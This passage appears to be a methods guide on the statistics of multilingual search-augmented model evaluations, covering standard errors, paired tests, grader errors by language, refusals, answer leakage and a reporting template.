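A score of 50% on 80 questions has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. OpenAI Deep Research's score of 42.9% on the 289 questions of BrowseComp-ZH has a standard error of 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 39% to 61% for the first score and from 37% to 49% for the second.

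Asking the same questions with and without search makes the gain more precise, because a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions and much of the effect of its difficulty cancels out. If f is the share of all questions that search fixes and s the share it spoils, the gain is f − s and its standard error is

SE(gain) = √((f + s − (f − s)²)/n)

In English, f is 0.32 and s is 0.02, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. In Thai, f is 0.42 and s is 0.02, which gives 3.7 points. If the tester had used different questions for the two conditions, the standard errors would have been 4.1 and 4.5 points. The tester would then have needed 32% more questions in English and 43% more in Thai to match the precision of the paired test.

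Pairing can help much more when the two sets of answers are very similar. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful. Pairing helps less here because search changes so many answers.

### The difference between two gains

If the English and Thai questions are different, as native questions are, the standard error of the difference between the gains is

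SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(3.5² + 3.7²) = 5.1 points

Search added 10 points more in Thai than in English, but the 95% interval of −0.1 to 20.1 just includes zero, so it's unclear whether search adds more points in Thai. The languages differ more clearly in the share of errors that search removed, which was 25 points higher in English, with an interval of roughly 12 to 38.

With parallel questions, the tester can subtract the change in English from the change in Thai for each question. The average of these differences is the difference in gain, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. Another way to write this is

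SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the changes in the two languages. If r is 0.3, the standard error falls to 4.3 points and the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 18.4 points, which excludes zero. But r can also be negative, which widens the interval. This happens when a model without search answers many questions correctly only in English, because search then corrects its Thai answers to those questions and leaves its English answers unchanged. The tester has to calculate r from the answers to each question.

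Most tests are too small for this kind of comparison. Most of MSQA's languages have roughly 80 questions each. With that many questions per language and the same proportions as in the example, the interval would be about 16 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 800 questions per language.

### Repeated runs and related questions

Repeating the same questions narrows the confidence interval less than adding new ones. Chen and colleagues ran 1,064 questions five times, which gave 5,320 responses per model. If those were 5,320 separate questions, a score of 40% would have a 95% interval of about 1.3 points either way. Their own check on 15 models found an average of 2.45 points. A single run would have given about 2.9, so the four extra runs narrowed the interval only a little.

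Counting repeated answers as new questions can make a result look far more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating standard errors, cites a finding that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

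A tester can avoid this mistake by averaging the runs for each question, then treating each question as one observation. Questions that share a source also need to be grouped, because their answers are likely to be found or missed together, as with the 81 *NaijaFacts* answers that come from one report. The tester can allow for this by resampling whole source groups when calculating the interval.

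### Graders that make more mistakes in some languages

The answer to one BrowseComp-ZH question is 父母爱情 in simplified Chinese characters. A program that looks for an exact match would mark the same answer wrong if it were written in traditional characters (父母愛情). The same problem arises if a model writes the name of the Bosnian town Čelinac in Cyrillic (Челинац). Language models used as graders can accept such variants. Chen and colleagues told theirs to accept spelling variants, translated names and transliterations that clearly refer to the right answer.

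They also measured how often the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human annotators in each of nine languages:

| Language | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 100% | 0 of 66 |
| French, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean | 98.5% each | 1 of 67 each |
| Portuguese | 98.5% | 1 of 66 |
| Spanish | 97.0% | 2 of 67 |
| Russian | 97.0% | 2 of 66 |
| Malay | 95.5% | 3 of 67 |

These checks show no sign that non-Latin scripts cause more grading errors. The grader disagreed with people on 4 of 266 answers in Thai, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and on 8 of 334 in the other five languages. But the samples are too small to show that the grader is equally reliable in all nine languages. Three disagreements in 67 answers, for example, are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. Reliably telling a 2% error rate from a 5% one would take about 600 checked answers in each language.

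Aji and colleagues had other models regrade 3,384 answers in 13 languages. The strictest grader, Kimi K2 Thinking, accepted 27 fewer answers than the original graders, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. But the published comparison isn't broken down by language. In the extreme case that all 27 were in one language with an average number of answers, accuracy in that language would fall by about 10 points.

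Grading errors also affect the gain. If the grader rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, then

measured gain = true gain × (1 − a − b)

If the grader rejects 10% of right answers in Thai and makes no other mistakes, a true gain of 40 points, from 20% to 60%, appears as 36. The error is larger if search changes how the model writes names, for example if the model copies an English spelling from a page. If the grader rejects 2% of right answers without search and 10% with search, the measured gain is 34.4 points.

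Testers can reduce these errors by giving the grader a list of accepted spellings for each answer, as the question writers for HyperBrowseComp did. They should also hand-check a sample of answers from both conditions in every language.

### Refusals and outdated answers

Refusals can inflate the gain more in one language than in another. If the model in the example declined 30% of the Thai questions without search, guessing could have raised its score from 20% to as much as 50%. Search might then have added only 10 points instead of 40.

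Answers that change after the test is written usually make search look worse, because a model that finds the new answer is marked wrong. This affects the comparison between languages if one language's question set is older or contains more facts that change.

To avoid this, *LiveBrowseComp* excludes facts such as box-office totals, league standings and chart positions. Aji and colleagues had a second person check that any time-sensitive wording was limited to a definite period. Facts can still change unexpectedly, so the answers that search appears to have made wrong are worth checking. The invented example has only four such answers in each language.

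### Finding the test's answers online

A searching model can also find the test questions and their answers online, which makes search look better than it is. Wang and colleagues looked for this on six sets of English medical questions, mainly using an agent from Alibaba called Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguished between three kinds of leak:

- The search results include a site that hosts the test or similar exam questions.
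- The agent opens a page that contains the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and its answer.

Only the last kind was consistently associated with higher accuracy. On the MedQA dataset, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time just before such a leak and 90% just after. The difference somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a missing answer was counted as wrong.

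In the worst-affected set, MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Based on the published counts, excluding those questions would lower its accuracy from 87.3% to about 84.9%. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflated accuracy on their tests by up to 4%.

Leaks may well differ between languages because search tools differ. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, while Step Deep Research, from a Chinese developer, did so for 9. Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search system is more oriented towards Chinese and may therefore find fewer English copies. They didn't test this with Chinese questions. If they are right, an English-oriented search tool could inflate the gain on English tests more than on Chinese ones.

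A high leak rate can have only a small effect. Gemini Deep Research scored 97% without search, so leaks could have added at most 3 percentage points.

To find leaks, a tester can search the saved pages for long stretches of each question's wording. If the questions were translated, the tester also has to search for the English originals. A model asked a Thai version of a SimpleQA question could find the English question and its answer online, and searching the saved pages for only the Thai wording would miss it. The tester should then remove the leaked questions from the results both with and without web search, and recalculate the gain.

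### A template for reporting results

A report should start with the model version, the dates of the runs, the search tool, the limits on length and searches, the instruction about guessing and the grader. It should also describe where the questions came from and how the testers filtered them. The results can then go in a table like this one, which continues the invented example with different questions in each language and, for simplicity, one run per condition:

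| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Questions kept, out of all candidates | 200 of 260 | 200 of 230 |
| Correct without search | 60% | 20% |
| Correct with search | 90% | 60% |
| Not attempted, without and with search | 5%, 1% | 30%, 4% |
| Search gain (95% interval) | 30 points (23 to 37) | 40 points (33 to 47) |
| Share of errors removed (95% interval) | 75% (63% to 83%) | 50% (41% to 58%) |
| Fixed and spoiled by search | 64, 4 | 84, 4 |
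| Grader's agreement with people | 294 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Questions with leaked answers | 6 | 0 |
| Runs that failed | 2 of 400 | 9 of 400 |
| Queries in the question's language | 99% | 35% |

The difference between the gains goes below the table, here 10 points with an interval of −0.1 to 20.1. Aji and colleagues also recommend giving the number of runs that the testers repeated or couldn't score, because leaving failed runs out of the calculation can raise a model's accuracy.

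### Questions to ask about English-only claims

Many claims about search rest only on English tests, such as the claim that search makes models nearly perfect on short factual questions. Before applying one to another language, it helps to ask:

- Did the researchers run the same model on the same questions without search?
- Did they remove questions that models could answer from memory, or that search could answer easily?
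- Are the answers mostly on English Wikipedia, or also in places such as local newspapers and archives?
- Does the search tool index pages in the other language, and is it the tool you plan to use?
- Could the model have found the test itself online?
- Is the claim about what can happen or how often it happens? One well-run English test can show that search sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones. Finding out how often this happens in Thai takes a test in Thai.
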